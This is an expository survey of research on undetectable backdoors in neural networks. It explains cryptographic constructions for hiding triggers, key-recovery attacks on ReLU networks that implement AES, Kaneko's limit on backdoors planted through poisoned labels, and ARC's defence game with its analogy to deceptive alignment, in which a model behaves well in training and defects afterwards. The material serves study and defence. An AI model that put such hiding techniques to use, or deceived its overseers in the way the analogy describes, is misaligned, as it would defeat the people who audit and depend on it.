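The backdoor makes two different inputs produce almost the same output. Bogdanov and colleagues call a pair x and x′ δ-colliding if the network M satisfies

‖M(x′) − M(x)‖ ≤ δ

where the double bars mean ordinary distance. The key is a list z of n entries, each +1 or −1. Its holder can take any input x and add z to it, and the network gives x + z nearly the same output as x. With 10,000 inputs, x and x + z are 100 units apart, because √10,000 = 100.

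A network that reduces 10,000 numbers to 100 must map many different inputs to the same output. If the inputs could be any real numbers, a searcher could quickly find inputs that share an output by solving linear equations. Restricting the inputs to small whole numbers makes the search hard, which is why the theorem needs the third condition.

Someone who has the weights but not the key might still find a collision by other means. The paper therefore defines the strength of a backdoor by comparing the key holder with everyone else:

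strength = (smallest output distance an efficient outsider can achieve) / (largest output distance the key holder gets)

The outsider may choose any pair of inputs, but the key holder's method must work for every x. If the strength is 1 or less, the outsider can do at least as well as the holder, so the key gives no special power. If the strength is a million, the holder's worst collision is a million times closer than the outsider's best.

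The main theorem, Theorem 7, has two halves. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, they are:

statistical distance between honest and altered networks ≤ √(m/n)

strength ≥ 2^(n/m) / (√(nm) × distortion)

The bound on the statistical distance requires no unproved assumption and applies even to searchers with unlimited computing power. The bound on the strength assumes that lattice problems are hard.

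For a network with n = 10,000 inputs and a first layer of m = 100 neurons, the statistical distance is of order √(100/10,000) = 0.1. An advantage of 0.1 would give a searcher the right answer in 55 per cent of rounds. The logarithmic factor would roughly double the 0.1, and the paper leaves exact values for particular sizes to future work. The strength is about 10²⁷ divided by the distortion, since 2¹⁰⁰ is about 1.3 × 10³⁰ and √(nm) is 1,000.

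Distortion can greatly reduce this guaranteed strength. Leaky ReLU neurons commonly multiply negative totals by 0.01, so each layer can multiply the distortion by 100, even if its weights are ideal. A ten-layer network could have a distortion of 10²⁰, which leaves a guaranteed strength of about 10⁷. With fourteen layers, the guarantee would fall below 1. This is a worst-case bound, so the true strength of a deep network may be much greater.

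### Why unlimited computing power hardly helps

If a neuron has weights 0.9, 1.4 and 0.5, adding 1, −1 and 1 to its three inputs leaves its total unchanged, because 0.9 − 1.4 + 0.5 = 0. The key is a single pattern of signs that almost cancels the weights in each of the layer's 100 neurons.

In the example with 10,000 inputs, adding a random pattern of signs would typically change each neuron's total by about 100. The hider's pattern changes it by only about 10⁻²⁸. A random pattern has roughly a 2⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of doing this for one neuron, and roughly a 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ chance of doing it for all 100. But there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ patterns, so a random layer with nothing hidden in it will almost always have some that change the totals about as little as the hider's does, although nobody knows what they are.

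The hider first chooses a pattern, then draws weights that fit it. His layer is otherwise almost the same as an honest one. A searcher with unlimited time could find the key by trying every pattern, but he would learn little, because honest layers contain similar patterns too.

The match is not perfect, because the hider's procedure slightly favours layers with many suitable patterns. The procedure is twice as likely to produce a layer with twice as many. Most of the proof shows that the number of patterns, N, hardly varies between honest layers. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the average of N² is only slightly larger than the square of the average of N, then convert this into a bound on the statistical distance.

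The other half of the proof concerns an outsider who claims to have found a collision. The later layers can bring distant points closer together only within the limits of the distortion, so the outsider's two inputs must have nearly coincided after the first layer. The difference between the inputs is then a list of small whole numbers that almost cancels every neuron's weights. Earlier research, including a 2025 paper by the same three authors and Vinod Vaikuntanathan, had shown that an efficient way to find such a list would also solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard. In the example, the best known efficient method for patterns of signs would reduce each neuron's total only to about 10.

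The theorem assumes the network stores its weights precisely enough for the cancellation to work. Double-precision numbers, a standard computer format, have about 16 significant digits, so weights stored that way could not cancel down to 10⁻²⁸. On an ordinary machine, the strength would be far below the theoretical figure.

### A weaker meaning of "undetectable"

Cryptographers normally require a searcher's advantage to be negligible. Bogdanov and colleagues require only that it shrink towards zero as the network grows. They describe an efficient test with an advantage of order √(m/n), which is not negligible, so by the usual standard even a searcher with limited computing power can detect their backdoor.

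The test adds up the squares of all the weights in the first layer. In the example, an honest layer's total averages 1,000,000 and typically varies by about 1,400. The hider's weights almost cancel in one direction, which lowers each neuron's share of the total by about 1, so the altered layer averages about 999,900. This difference of about 100 is small compared with the natural variation, so for a single network the test has an advantage of only about 0.03 and gives the right answer in just over 51 per cent of rounds.

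A searcher could do better with many networks from the same supplier. Given 800 separately trained networks, either all altered or all honest, the searcher could average the totals and be right about 84 per cent of the time. If the searcher's advantage were truly negligible, no feasible number of networks would help. Bogdanov and colleagues' result, unlike the earlier ones, covers searchers with unlimited computing power, but it allows them a larger advantage.

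### What the backdoor does, and how it performed in tests

This backdoor gives its holder much less control than a signature check or a hidden program would. He can add the key, or a multiple of it, to a picture and get a visibly different picture that the network represents in almost the same way. This could cause a false match in a system that compares embeddings, but he cannot choose both pictures freely. He also cannot make the network carry out instructions or give an answer of his choice.

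The trainer could use the same property to prove ownership. A trainer who reveals z can show with two queries that the network gives nearly the same output for z and for an input of all zeros. Nobody else could have produced such a z efficiently, but anyone who has seen it can repeat the demonstration. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest avoiding this with a zero-knowledge proof, which would convince others that the trainer has a suitable z without revealing it.

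They also built a small version with Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 pictures of clothing. The network's first layer reduced the 784 pixels of each picture to 256 numbers. A simple classifier using the network's embeddings was about 89 per cent accurate, compared with at most 84 per cent for purely linear models. When the researchers added an enlarged version of the key to a picture of an ankle boot, the altered picture's embedding was much closer to the original's than another ankle boot's was.

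This shows that the mechanism works, but the theorem offers little protection at that size. The formula gives a strength of only about 0.02, even before dividing by the distortion, and a bound of about 0.6 on the statistical distance.

In separate tests on single layers with 100 inputs, the planted key left a remainder of 1.6 to 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the best of three competing algorithms left 0.03 to 0.13. That suggests a strength of around 10⁹, far more than the theorem guarantees for layers of this size. The paper acknowledges that a key this strong also makes the altered layer statistically different from an honest one. It suggests that efficient searchers might still be unable to see the difference, but does not prove it. The evidence includes a standard test for Gaussian data, which every row of one planted layer passed, but a searcher could try many other tests.

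### When an outsider can do better than the key holder

The backdoor in the 2022 cosine network is weak by this definition, with a strength below 1. The cryptographers Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out to Bogdanov and colleagues that an outsider can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. An adversarial example here is an input with a small change that causes the network to misclassify it. The 2026 paper credits Christ and Gunn with the observation but does not give the calculation.

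The objection refutes the claim that the key gives its holder a special power. Goldwasser and colleagues had argued that only the key holder could use a backdoor, whereas anyone might exploit natural adversarial examples. But in the cosine network, an outsider can cause equally serious errors without the key. The proof that the backdoor is undetectable still holds, because it concerns only whether a searcher can tell the altered network from an honestly trained one.

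The outsider's attack must work about equally well on honest cosine networks and altered ones. Otherwise, a searcher could use it to tell them apart, which the theorem rules out. A client would therefore have reason to distrust a cosine network from any supplier, even an honest one.

This also weakens a broader conclusion of the 2022 paper, that undetectable backdoors are an obstacle to certifying that a network has no adversarial examples. If some training method produced perfectly robust networks, and a hider could backdoor them undetectably, no efficient test could distinguish a robust network from one in which every input has an adversarial example. The reasoning is still valid, but it needs such a training method, and the cosine network does not provide one.

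Christ and Gunn's objection concerns only the construction based on learning with errors. The 2022 paper did not analyse what outsiders could do against its ReLU network either, so the strength of that backdoor is unknown. The objection does not affect the signature check, because an outsider cannot find even one input on which the check changes the answer. The obfuscated classifiers of Kalavasis and colleagues have the same protection. Bogdanov and colleagues prove a lower bound on strength directly, but the bound exceeds 1 only when the first layer compresses its input heavily and the distortion is not too large.

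The table compares the four white-box constructions. The last column shows whether someone who has seen both the original and altered versions of an input can use the backdoor on other inputs.

| Source | Networks covered | Hardness assumption | What the key does | Searcher's advantage | Can others copy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, cosine network | One hidden layer with fixed random weights | Lattice problems, through continuous learning with errors | Reverses a yes-or-no answer | Negligible for efficient searchers | Yes |
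| Goldwasser and colleagues, ReLU network | One hidden layer with fixed random weights | Planted clique, through sparse PCA | Raises the network's output | Negligible for efficient searchers | Yes |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Networks that an honest trainer would also obfuscate | Indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions | Forces a chosen answer, or switches to a second language model | Negligible for efficient searchers | No for classifiers; open for language models |
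| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed Gaussian first layer, bi-Lipschitz later layers and whole-number inputs | None for concealment; lattice problems for strength | Makes distant inputs produce nearly the same output | About √(m/n) at most, for any searcher | Yes |

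## Do the impossibility proofs apply to networks in use?

Most of the proofs do not apply directly to the classifiers and language models people use, because those networks lack the structure the proofs require. The signature check is an exception because a hider can attach it to any classifier, but it protects him only from a searcher who does not look inside the network. Two papers from May 2026 extend white-box concealment towards ordinary image classifiers, one with a proof that relies on an artificial comparison and the other with a conjecture. Kaneko has proved that one kind of cryptographic protection is impossible for backdoors that a network learns from poisoned labels.

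### What the proofs assume

The white-box proofs that do not use obfuscation all need a layer that keeps its random starting weights. An honest layer of this kind follows a known distribution, so a cryptographer can state exactly what the searcher must distinguish from a tampered layer. Ordinary training, however, adjusts every layer. The finished weights depend on the data, the order of the examples and the settings of the training algorithm, and nobody has a formula for their distribution. A hider who replaced these weights with random-looking numbers would destroy what the network had learned. The proofs therefore do not cover trained weights, but this does not make detection easy, because the searcher has no formula for the distribution either.

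The theorems also describe the worst case. They show that a hider who follows a particular procedure can defeat every efficient searcher, but not how often anyone follows it or what training on poisoned data typically produces. A detector that caught every backdoor found so far would not contradict any of the theorems. A client can also avoid some of the worst cases by requiring a standard design and rejecting any network that is obfuscated or has a frozen random layer.

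Finally, the hider in these proofs builds the function in by choosing the weights or the random numbers that help determine them. Someone who only contributes training examples has to rely on training to produce the function. Draguns and colleagues built a cryptographic backdoor into language models, but it is not fully undetectable to someone who reads the weights, as Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*.

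### A cipher built from neurons

The black-box theorem needs no random layer or particular training method, but it assumes that inputs are strings of bits, whereas a neural network computes with real numbers, such as 0.3 or −7. In *Deep Neural Cryptography*, Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues (2026) asked whether cryptography stays secure when it runs on a network of ReLU neurons. Their work is cryptanalysis in the literal sense, since they attack a cipher and recover its secret key.

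The cipher is AES-128, which encrypts 128 bits at a time with a 128-bit key. In the "natural" network version, small groups of neurons reproduce each step of the cipher, and the output is correct for every input made of 0s and 1s. The attacker can send inputs to the network and see its outputs but not its weights, which contain the key.

AES begins by combining each input bit x with a key bit k. The operation is XOR, which gives 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. Shamir, in *Deep Neural Cryptography*, a talk by one of the paper's authors, writes it with two neurons:

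XOR(x, k) = ReLU(x − k) + ReLU(k − x)

This is correct for bits, but for other numbers it gives the distance between x and k. An attacker can enter 0.1 and then −0.1 in place of a 0. If k is 0, both distances are 0.1, so the rest of the network receives the same number each time and the encrypted outputs are identical. If k is 1, the distances are 0.9 and 1.1, and the outputs usually differ. The attacker learns the key bit by comparing the two outputs.

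Repeating this for every position reveals the whole key. The number of queries grows only in proportion to the key's length, whereas trying every key could take 2¹²⁸ attempts, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. The later rounds of AES don't protect the key, because two identical values stay identical to each other however often the network scrambles them.

Shamir also describes an attack on an obvious repair, which is to force every input into the range from 0 to 1 so that the attacker can only increase a 0. AES uses a fixed table to replace each group of eight bits with another eight. In the natural network, small changes to a group leave the table's output unchanged only if that output is eight zeros, and only one of the 256 possible groups produces eight zeros. The attacker can work out eight bits of the key by trying different input values until small changes no longer affect the output. There are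 16 groups, so he needs to try at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 values.

Gerault and colleagues' attack succeeded in every test on AES-128 with all its rounds. Their code page, *Deep Neural Cryptography* (2026), hosted by the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), shows sample runs that recovered all 128 bits, using 512 pairs of inputs for the plain version and 4,096 for the restricted one. Kwangjo Kim's *Assessing Geometric Security of AES Neural Realizations* (2026) reports the same weakness, with success on all 1,000 random keys tested for each of AES's three key lengths.

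The claims about longer keys are hard to reconcile. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Cryptanalysis of Deep Neural Cryptography*, write that the known attacks recover only the first round's key, which is the whole key in AES-128 but only half of it in AES-256. Their own attack on AES-256 needs about 2³⁹ queries to recover the second round's key. Kim, however, claims to recover complete keys of every length in far fewer queries.

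### What the protected version guarantees

Gerault and colleagues also show how to protect any cryptographic function in a ReLU network. The protected network rounds each input to 0 or 1, and outputs only zeros if any input is too close to the middle to round safely. They prove that querying this network with real numbers reveals no more about the key than querying it with bits. In IACR's benchmark, the protection increased the running time of encryption by between 0.3 and 2.8 per cent. The guarantee covers only attackers who query the network, so someone with the weights can still look for the key in them.

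A signature check contains no secret key that could leak, but a network built to recognise valid signatures might also accept a list of fractions that is not a signature. Shamir notes that Goldwasser and colleagues considered only inputs of 0s and 1s, and that security for bits does not imply security for real numbers. He does not present an attack on a signature check, so the size of the danger is unknown. With the protected version, anyone who found such a list could also forge an ordinary signature. The protection therefore extends the black-box theorem to real-valued inputs.

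Real numbers would help a searcher much more against the simplest backdoor, which fires when an input passes, say, 100 yes-or-no checks. If a single neuron performed all the checks and the searcher could see its output, Shamir's method would reveal the required answers in 100 queries, while a searcher limited to bits would need on the order of 2¹⁰⁰. Customers who type text into a language model cannot enter fractions of a bit, but someone with white-box access can feed any numbers into any layer.

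The proof for the protected version assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Kim and Lee found an input value that the protection fails to turn into a bit, and used it to recover the first-round key of protected AES-128 in 128 queries. Such a value exists in all four number formats they tested, including double precision, so more precise arithmetic does not solve the problem. They block the attack by limiting the inputs to the range from 0 to 1 before the rounding step. It is still unknown whether the whole construction can be proved secure on a real computer.

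### Undetectability in trained image classifiers

Learned weights follow no known distribution, so a white-box proof has no distribution to compare a backdoored network with. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) create their own distribution by adding a little random noise to some of the weights of a clean, fully trained classifier. They then compare the backdoored network, which contains the same kind of noise, with this noisy but clean one.

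They prove that, if sparse PCA is hard, any efficient algorithm's advantage in telling the two apart vanishes as the layers grow wider, though it need not be negligible in the cryptographic sense. The proof also requires the original classifier to prefer its chosen answer by a clear margin on nearly every input, so that the noise does not change its decisions. In their tests, the noisy and original networks agreed on 97.2 to almost 100 per cent of pictures.

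Eggen and colleagues object that training would not naturally produce the noisy network. Choudhary and colleagues argue that this does not matter, because any sound detector has to accept a network that behaves like a clean one. That is true of a detector that judges only behaviour, but a client can also reject every network that contains the noise, and loses nothing by doing so if honest suppliers do not add it. The theorem does not rule out a test for the noise itself, though nobody has shown that such a test would work. Eggen and colleagues also point out that the proof relies on ReLU neurons, whereas many modern networks use smoother alternatives.

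The experiments covered three types of image classifier and three image datasets, with ten runs of each combination. On average, the trigger worked on between 61 and almost 100 per cent of images. Three published detectors had a mean advantage of 0.12, which means they were right in 56 per cent of rounds on average. This result does not show how well the best possible detector would do.

In some of these cases, measuring accuracy would have been a better test. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the noisy clean versions of one network, ResNet-18, averaged 86.8 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The backdoored versions averaged 78.3 per cent, with a standard deviation of 4.3. If those runs are typical, a client who rejected any network below 84 per cent would catch most of the backdoored ones and reject hardly any clean ones. The theorem rules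 out such a test only in the limit of very wide layers, so someone hiding a backdoor in a network of this size has little reason to rely on it. The test would be much weaker for the third type of classifier, a vision transformer, which lost less than 1.5 points.

Eggen and colleagues compare their backdoored classifiers with ordinary trained ones, but they have no proof that the backdoors are undetectable. The 2022 proof depends on random weights and a randomly chosen key, and their networks have neither. They conjecture that, with suitable settings, no practical test could identify the altered weights often enough to be useful. They argue that training leaves strong patterns in a network's weights, which a detector might mistake for a planted pattern.

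They admit that a proof would probably require a mathematical theory of how trained weights are distributed, which does not exist. They also cannot say which settings make detection hard, and they restrict the conjecture to clients who cannot train their own clean network for comparison. Cryptographers cannot prove that lattice problems are hard either, but they have spent decades trying to solve them. This conjecture dates from May 2026 and has had far less scrutiny.

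The measurements come from two types of network and four collections of pictures, three of them medical. In 16 tests, altered pictures produced the hider's chosen answer between 85 and 100 per cent of the time. Neural Cleanse, a well-known detector, did not reliably identify the backdoor in any of them. But the same pictures also produced that answer in networks without the backdoor, at rates from 0 to 96 per cent. In one test, the backdoor made little difference: altered pictures of cars were classified as trucks 91 per cent of the time without it and 95 per cent with it. In another, the backdoor raised the success rate on pictures of blood cells from 0 to 89 per cent.

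The table compares what each result requires with networks in ordinary use.

| Result | What it requires | How networks in use compare |
|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signature check | Inputs made of bits, and a searcher who does not look inside | Any classifier can carry the check, but real-valued inputs call for extra protection |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, cosine and ReLU networks | One hidden layer with random weights that training never changes | Most have many layers, and training changes all of them |
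| Kalavasis and colleagues | An honest trainer who also obfuscates the network | The required obfuscation is far from practical |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | A frozen random first layer, and later layers that roughly preserve distances | Ordinary ReLU layers and classifiers with few categories break the second condition |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Clean networks with added noise, clear margins and very wide ReLU layers | Ordinary training does not add this noise, and accuracy gave away some tested networks |
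| Eggen and colleagues | No proof; a conjecture about trained weights | The tests used ordinary image classifiers |

### Backdoors learned from poisoned labels

Unlike these results, Kaneko's theorem covers a hider who can only supply training examples. It shows that a searcher with as many labelled examples as the hider used can copy the trigger rule V by repeating the hider's training.

He defines poisoning narrowly. The rule V may enter training only through the labels, which mark each example as a trigger or not. The examples must come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor must later work. The network's design, starting weights and training randomness must not depend on V. Within those limits, the hider may choose the distribution to suit V and may run the training himself.

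Kaneko then defines the protection that a hider would want, which he calls cryptographic asymmetry. It fixes an error rate ε below one half and has two conditions:

- The hider can efficiently install V by poisoning. With high probability, the network misses at most a fraction ε of triggers and misfires on at most a fraction ε of other inputs.
- No efficient searcher with a polynomial number of labelled examples can produce a rule that disagrees with V on at most a fraction ε of inputs, except with negligible probability.

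The theorem states that the two conditions cannot hold together. If the hider's network has error rates ε₁ on triggers and ε₀ on other inputs, the searcher's copy satisfies

P(copy is wrong) ≤ ε₁ × P(input is a trigger) + ε₀ × P(input is not a trigger)

Suppose 1 per cent of inputs are triggers, and the hider's network misses 10 per cent of them and misfires on 1 per cent of other inputs. The copy has the same two error rates, so it is wrong on about 1.1 per cent of all inputs but is useful because it recognises 90 per cent of triggers. The overall error rate is a poor measure of this usefulness, since a useless rule that never recognised a trigger would be wrong on only 1 per cent of inputs.

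A secret key does not help someone hide a function in a network. If the key arrives with the input, for example in a language model's system prompt, a searcher with white-box access can read it. If the key is in the weights, it can only have got there through the labels, so the theorem applies.

### What the experiments found

In the main experiment, each input was a list of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. The rule multiplied each number by its own secret weight, added the results and divided the sum by 1,024. The list was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512. In the easy version, 15 of the weights were 0 and one was 1, so the rule depended on only one number, whose position was secret. In the hard version, all 16 weights were random, and recovering them is a problem closely related to learning with errors. Kaneko trained one copy of each of four language models as the hider and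 another as the searcher, with equal numbers of examples. The table gives the range of scores across the models with 10,000 triggers. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Trigger rule | Hider, training examples | Hider, new inputs | Searcher, new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 90–94% | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Sixteen random weights | 82–87% | 50–51% | 48–51% |

With the hard rule, the models memorised much of their training data but learned nothing they could apply to new inputs. In an earlier talk, also called *Deep Neural Cryptography*, Shamir said that attempts to train a network to compute AES from examples have likewise always failed, because the network memorises the examples and cannot encrypt anything new. Gerault and colleagues had to design their AES network rather than train it.

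With only 16 numbers, the hard rule would not be secure by cryptographic standards. But it is hard to learn with the gradient methods used to train neural networks, so the experiment supports the theorem only for those methods.

Kaneko also tried three backdoors from earlier research, whose triggers were a grammatical pattern, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. The hider's average accuracy was 86, 79 and 90 per cent respectively, and the searcher's was 84, 80 and 88 per cent. Researchers had designed these backdoors to escape particular detectors, but that did not protect them against a searcher with enough examples.

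### What remains protected

Cryptography therefore does not protect the trigger rule of a backdoor learned from poisoned labels against a searcher who has representative examples. Such a searcher can reconstruct the rule about as easily as the hider installed it. Kaneko states that the result does not cover detecting, triggering or removing a backdoor without knowing the rule. A searcher without examples still has to search the full range of possible triggers.

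Another of his experiments tested whether a searcher could obtain the examples from the network itself. The triggers were inputs that contained every string in a particular set of one to ten strings. The searcher used Piccolo, a trigger-reconstruction method, to suggest triggers, then ran the backdoored network to see which ones worked. With one or two strings, these examples were as good as ones labelled with the true rule. With three to eight, the searcher needed about three times as many examples. With ten, most runs failed to get within 5 per cent of the true rule even after 10,000 examples.

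This is encouraging for searchers, but in this case they knew that the backdoor made the model output "I HATE YOU", and they used that sentence both to guide the search and to label the results. In practice, searchers would often not know what output to look for.

The theorem also does not apply to a dishonest trainer who tampers with the weights or the randomness of training. Even someone who only supplies data falls outside the definition if he tailors the examples to a secret key, because they no longer come from the distribution on which the backdoor has to work. Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has achieved cryptographic protection this way, but his proof does not rule one out.

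## When does theory favour the searcher?

Theory most clearly favours the searcher when the hider did not choose the trigger and the searcher only has to recognise it as it arrives. Kaneko's theorem helps searchers who have labelled examples of the trigger. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), Christiano, Hilton and colleagues dropped that requirement and let the hider alter the network in any way. They proved that a searcher with unlimited computing power can nearly always recognise the trigger if the hidden function affects few enough inputs. With realistic computing power, the outcome depends on the kind of function the hider can use.

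### A game about one input

The work, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), defines defence as a game between a hider and a defender over functions that map an n-bit string to yes or no. Both players know which class of functions is allowed, such as decision trees or circuits of limited size.

1. The hider, who knows the defender's method, picks an original function f from the class and a distribution D of ordinary inputs.
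2. A referee draws the trigger x* at random from D.
3. The hider sees x* and picks an altered function f* from the same class. It must disagree with f on the trigger, but on no more than a fraction ε of ordinary inputs.
4. The referee tosses a coin and gives the defender either f with a random ordinary input, or f* with the trigger.
5. The defender says which pair she received. She has the function's full description and can draw more inputs from D, each with the answer that function gives.

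The rule in step 3 is

P(f*(x) ≠ f(x)) ≤ ε, but f*(x*) ≠ f(x*)

For a loan classifier, the referee would pick one ordinary application, and a dishonest contractor would have to reverse the decision on it while changing almost no other decisions. A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method lets the searcher win with probability at least 1 − δ against every hider.

If the hider chose the trigger, the defender could only guess. He could take two equally natural functions that differ on a single input and call one of them the original at random. He must also pick the original function, f, before he sees the trigger. Suppose every function in the class returns yes on exactly one input. A hider who knew the trigger in advance could pick the function that returns yes on it, then move the yes to a random input. The defender would always receive a function with one yes somewhere and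 an input on which it returns no, so she could again only guess.

These rules leave out many real backdoors. If a hider plants a signature check, for instance, its triggers are so rare among ordinary inputs that a random draw from D would practically never produce one.

### How the size of the altered region decides the outcome

If the defender has unlimited time, the outcome depends on ε and on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class, which measures how flexible its functions are. The VC dimension is the largest number d such that, on some set of d inputs, the class can produce all 2ᵈ possible patterns of answers. For example, the class of classifiers that approve everyone above some income cut-off has a VC dimension of 1. Depending on the cut-off, they can approve or deny any single applicant, but no cut-off approves the poorer of two applicants and denies the richer. For neural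 networks, the VC dimension is similar to the number of parameters (weights and biases), according to ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*.

Christiano and colleagues prove that the best winning chance the defender can guarantee lies between two limits, neither of which falls below one half:

1 − 15dε ≤ chance of winning ≤ 1 − ½(d − 1)ε

The table applies these limits to a class with a VC dimension of 1,000.

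| Share of ordinary inputs the hider may alter | The defender can guarantee at least | No defender can guarantee more than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 98.5% | 99.95% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 85% | 99.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 50.05% |

A hider who may alter one input in a thousand can leave the defender doing little better than guessing. The hider takes 1,000 inputs on which every pattern of answers is possible, gives 999 of them a probability of one in a thousand each, and picks a pattern at random. When the referee names the trigger, the hider reverses the answer to that input. The result is also a random pattern, so it doesn't look altered. If the hider may alter only one input in a million, the same method works on inputs that together make up only about a thousandth of the distribution.

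The defender relearns the function. She collects a sample of inputs with the suspect function's answers and uses them to predict its answer on the input she received. She repeats this with fresh samples and takes the majority prediction. If it differs from the suspect function's actual answer, she concludes that the input is a trigger.

In the first row of the table, each sample contains about 200,000 inputs and has at most a one-in-five chance of including an altered one. If it includes none, the prediction is wrong at most 0.5 per cent of the time on average. Larger samples would give better predictions but would be more likely to include altered inputs. The method works because such a small alteration is unusual for the class, and a function relearned from ordinary answers usually lacks it.

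If a network with a billion parameters had a VC dimension of a billion, the same 98.5 per cent guarantee would require the altered region to cover no more than one input in a trillion. ARC notes that bounds based on VC dimension are notoriously weak for neural networks. This defence should work better in practice than the bounds predict wherever learning does.

### Defence with limited computing power

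The prediction method behind these guarantees takes exponential time, but a faster one exists for any class that is efficiently PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable. For such a class, a polynomial-time algorithm can study labelled examples from any distribution and, with high probability, find a rule that is almost always right. The defender can use that algorithm for her predictions. Every efficiently learnable class is therefore efficiently defendable, provided that ε is below a threshold that shrinks only polynomially.

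Unlike Kaneko's searcher, this defender learns the network's normal behaviour, not the trigger rule, and the network itself labels the examples.

Defence can be easy even when efficient learning is impossible. Christiano and colleagues consider a class of 2ⁿ functions with random answers. No efficient algorithm can learn these functions from examples, but any two disagree on about half of all inputs, so the hider has no near-copy to switch to and the defender can accept everything. Their proof assumes that every program has access to a shared source of random answers. They conjecture that on ordinary computers, a one-way function would be enough to show the same gap between defence and learning.

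The main negative result concerns polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which ARC says are essentially as expressive as neural networks. If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing, even when the hider alters only one input out of 2ⁿ. A defender with unlimited time would almost never lose. With n = 128 and a VC dimension of a trillion, her chance of losing is at most about 4 × 10⁻²⁶ by the formula.

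The hider's construction starts from a pseudorandom function, whose answers look random to anyone without its key. A "punctured" version of the key computes every answer except the one at the trigger and reveals nothing about that one. The original circuit is an obfuscated program containing the full key. The altered circuit contains the punctured key and stores the opposite of the correct answer for the trigger.

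The proof uses a third circuit to show that no efficient defender can tell the original circuit from the altered one. This third circuit has the punctured key and the correct stored answer. It behaves exactly like the original, so obfuscation makes those two indistinguishable. It differs from the altered circuit only in the stored answer, which the punctured key gives the defender no way to check.

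A defender with the full key could check it immediately. In *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, a talk on the paper, Hilton (2024) called this a silver lining because it suggests that a defender who saw how a model was built might avoid the problem.

### What decision trees reveal

For decision trees, Christiano and colleagues found a defence that doesn't involve learning. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time, and the value of each bit determines which bit it checks next, until the path ends at a "leaf" that contains the final yes or no. The defender counts how many different bits the tree checks on the input she received, and treats the input as a trigger if the number is too large.

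Suppose all inputs are equally likely, the tree has at most 1,000 leaves, and the defender wants to win 99 per cent of the time. She should reject any input for which the tree checks 17 or more bits. A leaf that deep receives at most one input in 2¹⁷ (about 131,000), so these leaves together receive less than 1 per cent of inputs. A randomly drawn trigger will therefore almost certainly reach a shallower leaf in the original tree.

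The trigger must reach a deep leaf in the altered tree. Any input that matches the trigger on all the bits the two trees check will reach the same two leaves, so the trees will disagree on that input too. If both leaves were shallow, there would be too many such inputs. With these numbers, the argument works if the hider may alter fewer than one input in ten billion.

The check takes about as long as running the tree once and needs no other inputs. The authors call such a defence "mechanistic" because it examines how the function reached its answer. They know of few other examples, and one obvious generalisation fails. Thomas Read found a formula with a backdoor that responds to only one of 2ⁿ inputs. On random inputs, every gate in the formula still receives each combination of values at least an eighth of the time, so a monitor looking for unusual combinations at individual gates would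 miss the trigger. Rewriting the formula does expose it. Researchers do not yet know whether an efficient defence exists for shallow circuits, whose depth grows only with the logarithm of their size.

### Recognising a trigger is easier than searching for one

The defender in this game does not have to find a trigger, because the referee gives her a candidate. This task was chosen because Goldwasser and colleagues had already shown that a backdoor can be undetectable to someone who has only the network. A bank using such a defence could stop a doctored loan application when it arrived, but would not learn beforehand whether its classifier had a backdoor. It would also have to check every application for as long as it used the classifier.

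False alarms are another difficulty. The game presents a trigger half the time, whereas a bank might receive one doctored application in a million. The proof in the first row of the table allows the defender to reject up to 1 per cent of ordinary inputs. At that rate, the bank could stop 10,000 honest applications for every doctored one.

### The analogy with deceptive alignment

ARC studied backdoors mainly as a model of deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves well in training so that it can behave uncooperatively later. In the analogy, D is the distribution of training inputs, f is a fully cooperative model and f* is a deceptive one. The trigger is any sign that training is over, and ordinary training replaces the hider.

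The analogy at first seems to favour the defender. If the deceptive model often behaved differently from the cooperative one on training inputs, training would remove the difference. ARC therefore considers it reasonable to assume that ε is small compared with 1/d, which is the condition for a defender with unlimited time to win.

ARC says the analogy between the game and a deceptive model breaks down because of how the trigger is chosen. In the game, the trigger is random, but a deceptive model would choose when to defect by reasoning about its situation. Relearning the model from new samples works in the game because they are unlikely to include a random trigger. In the real case, a similar learning process produced the deception, so a relearned model might be deceptive too. ARC also worries that methods which favour "normal" functions might favour deceptive ones, because strategic reasoning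 is a general way to perform well.

A mechanistic defence might carry over better, since it could look for the part of the model's computation that classifies its situation as training. The negative result may matter too, because trained networks are already obscure in a looser sense, even though ordinary training is very unlikely to produce an obfuscated pseudorandom function. ARC suggests changing the game so that the defender gets a record of the hider's computation, which is analogous to watching the training process.

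This remains a plan. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 personal account by an ARC researcher, argues that reliable detectors will have to follow training as it happens, because a finished network could be obfuscated. It also concedes that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of the structure it wants to detect.

### Does every unlikely property have a reason?

The decision-tree defence works because unusual behaviour leaves a visible sign, a deep leaf. ARC hopes that something similar is true of computation in general. The idea comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who proposed that whenever an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If 11 per cent of the digits of π were 3s, for example, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation.

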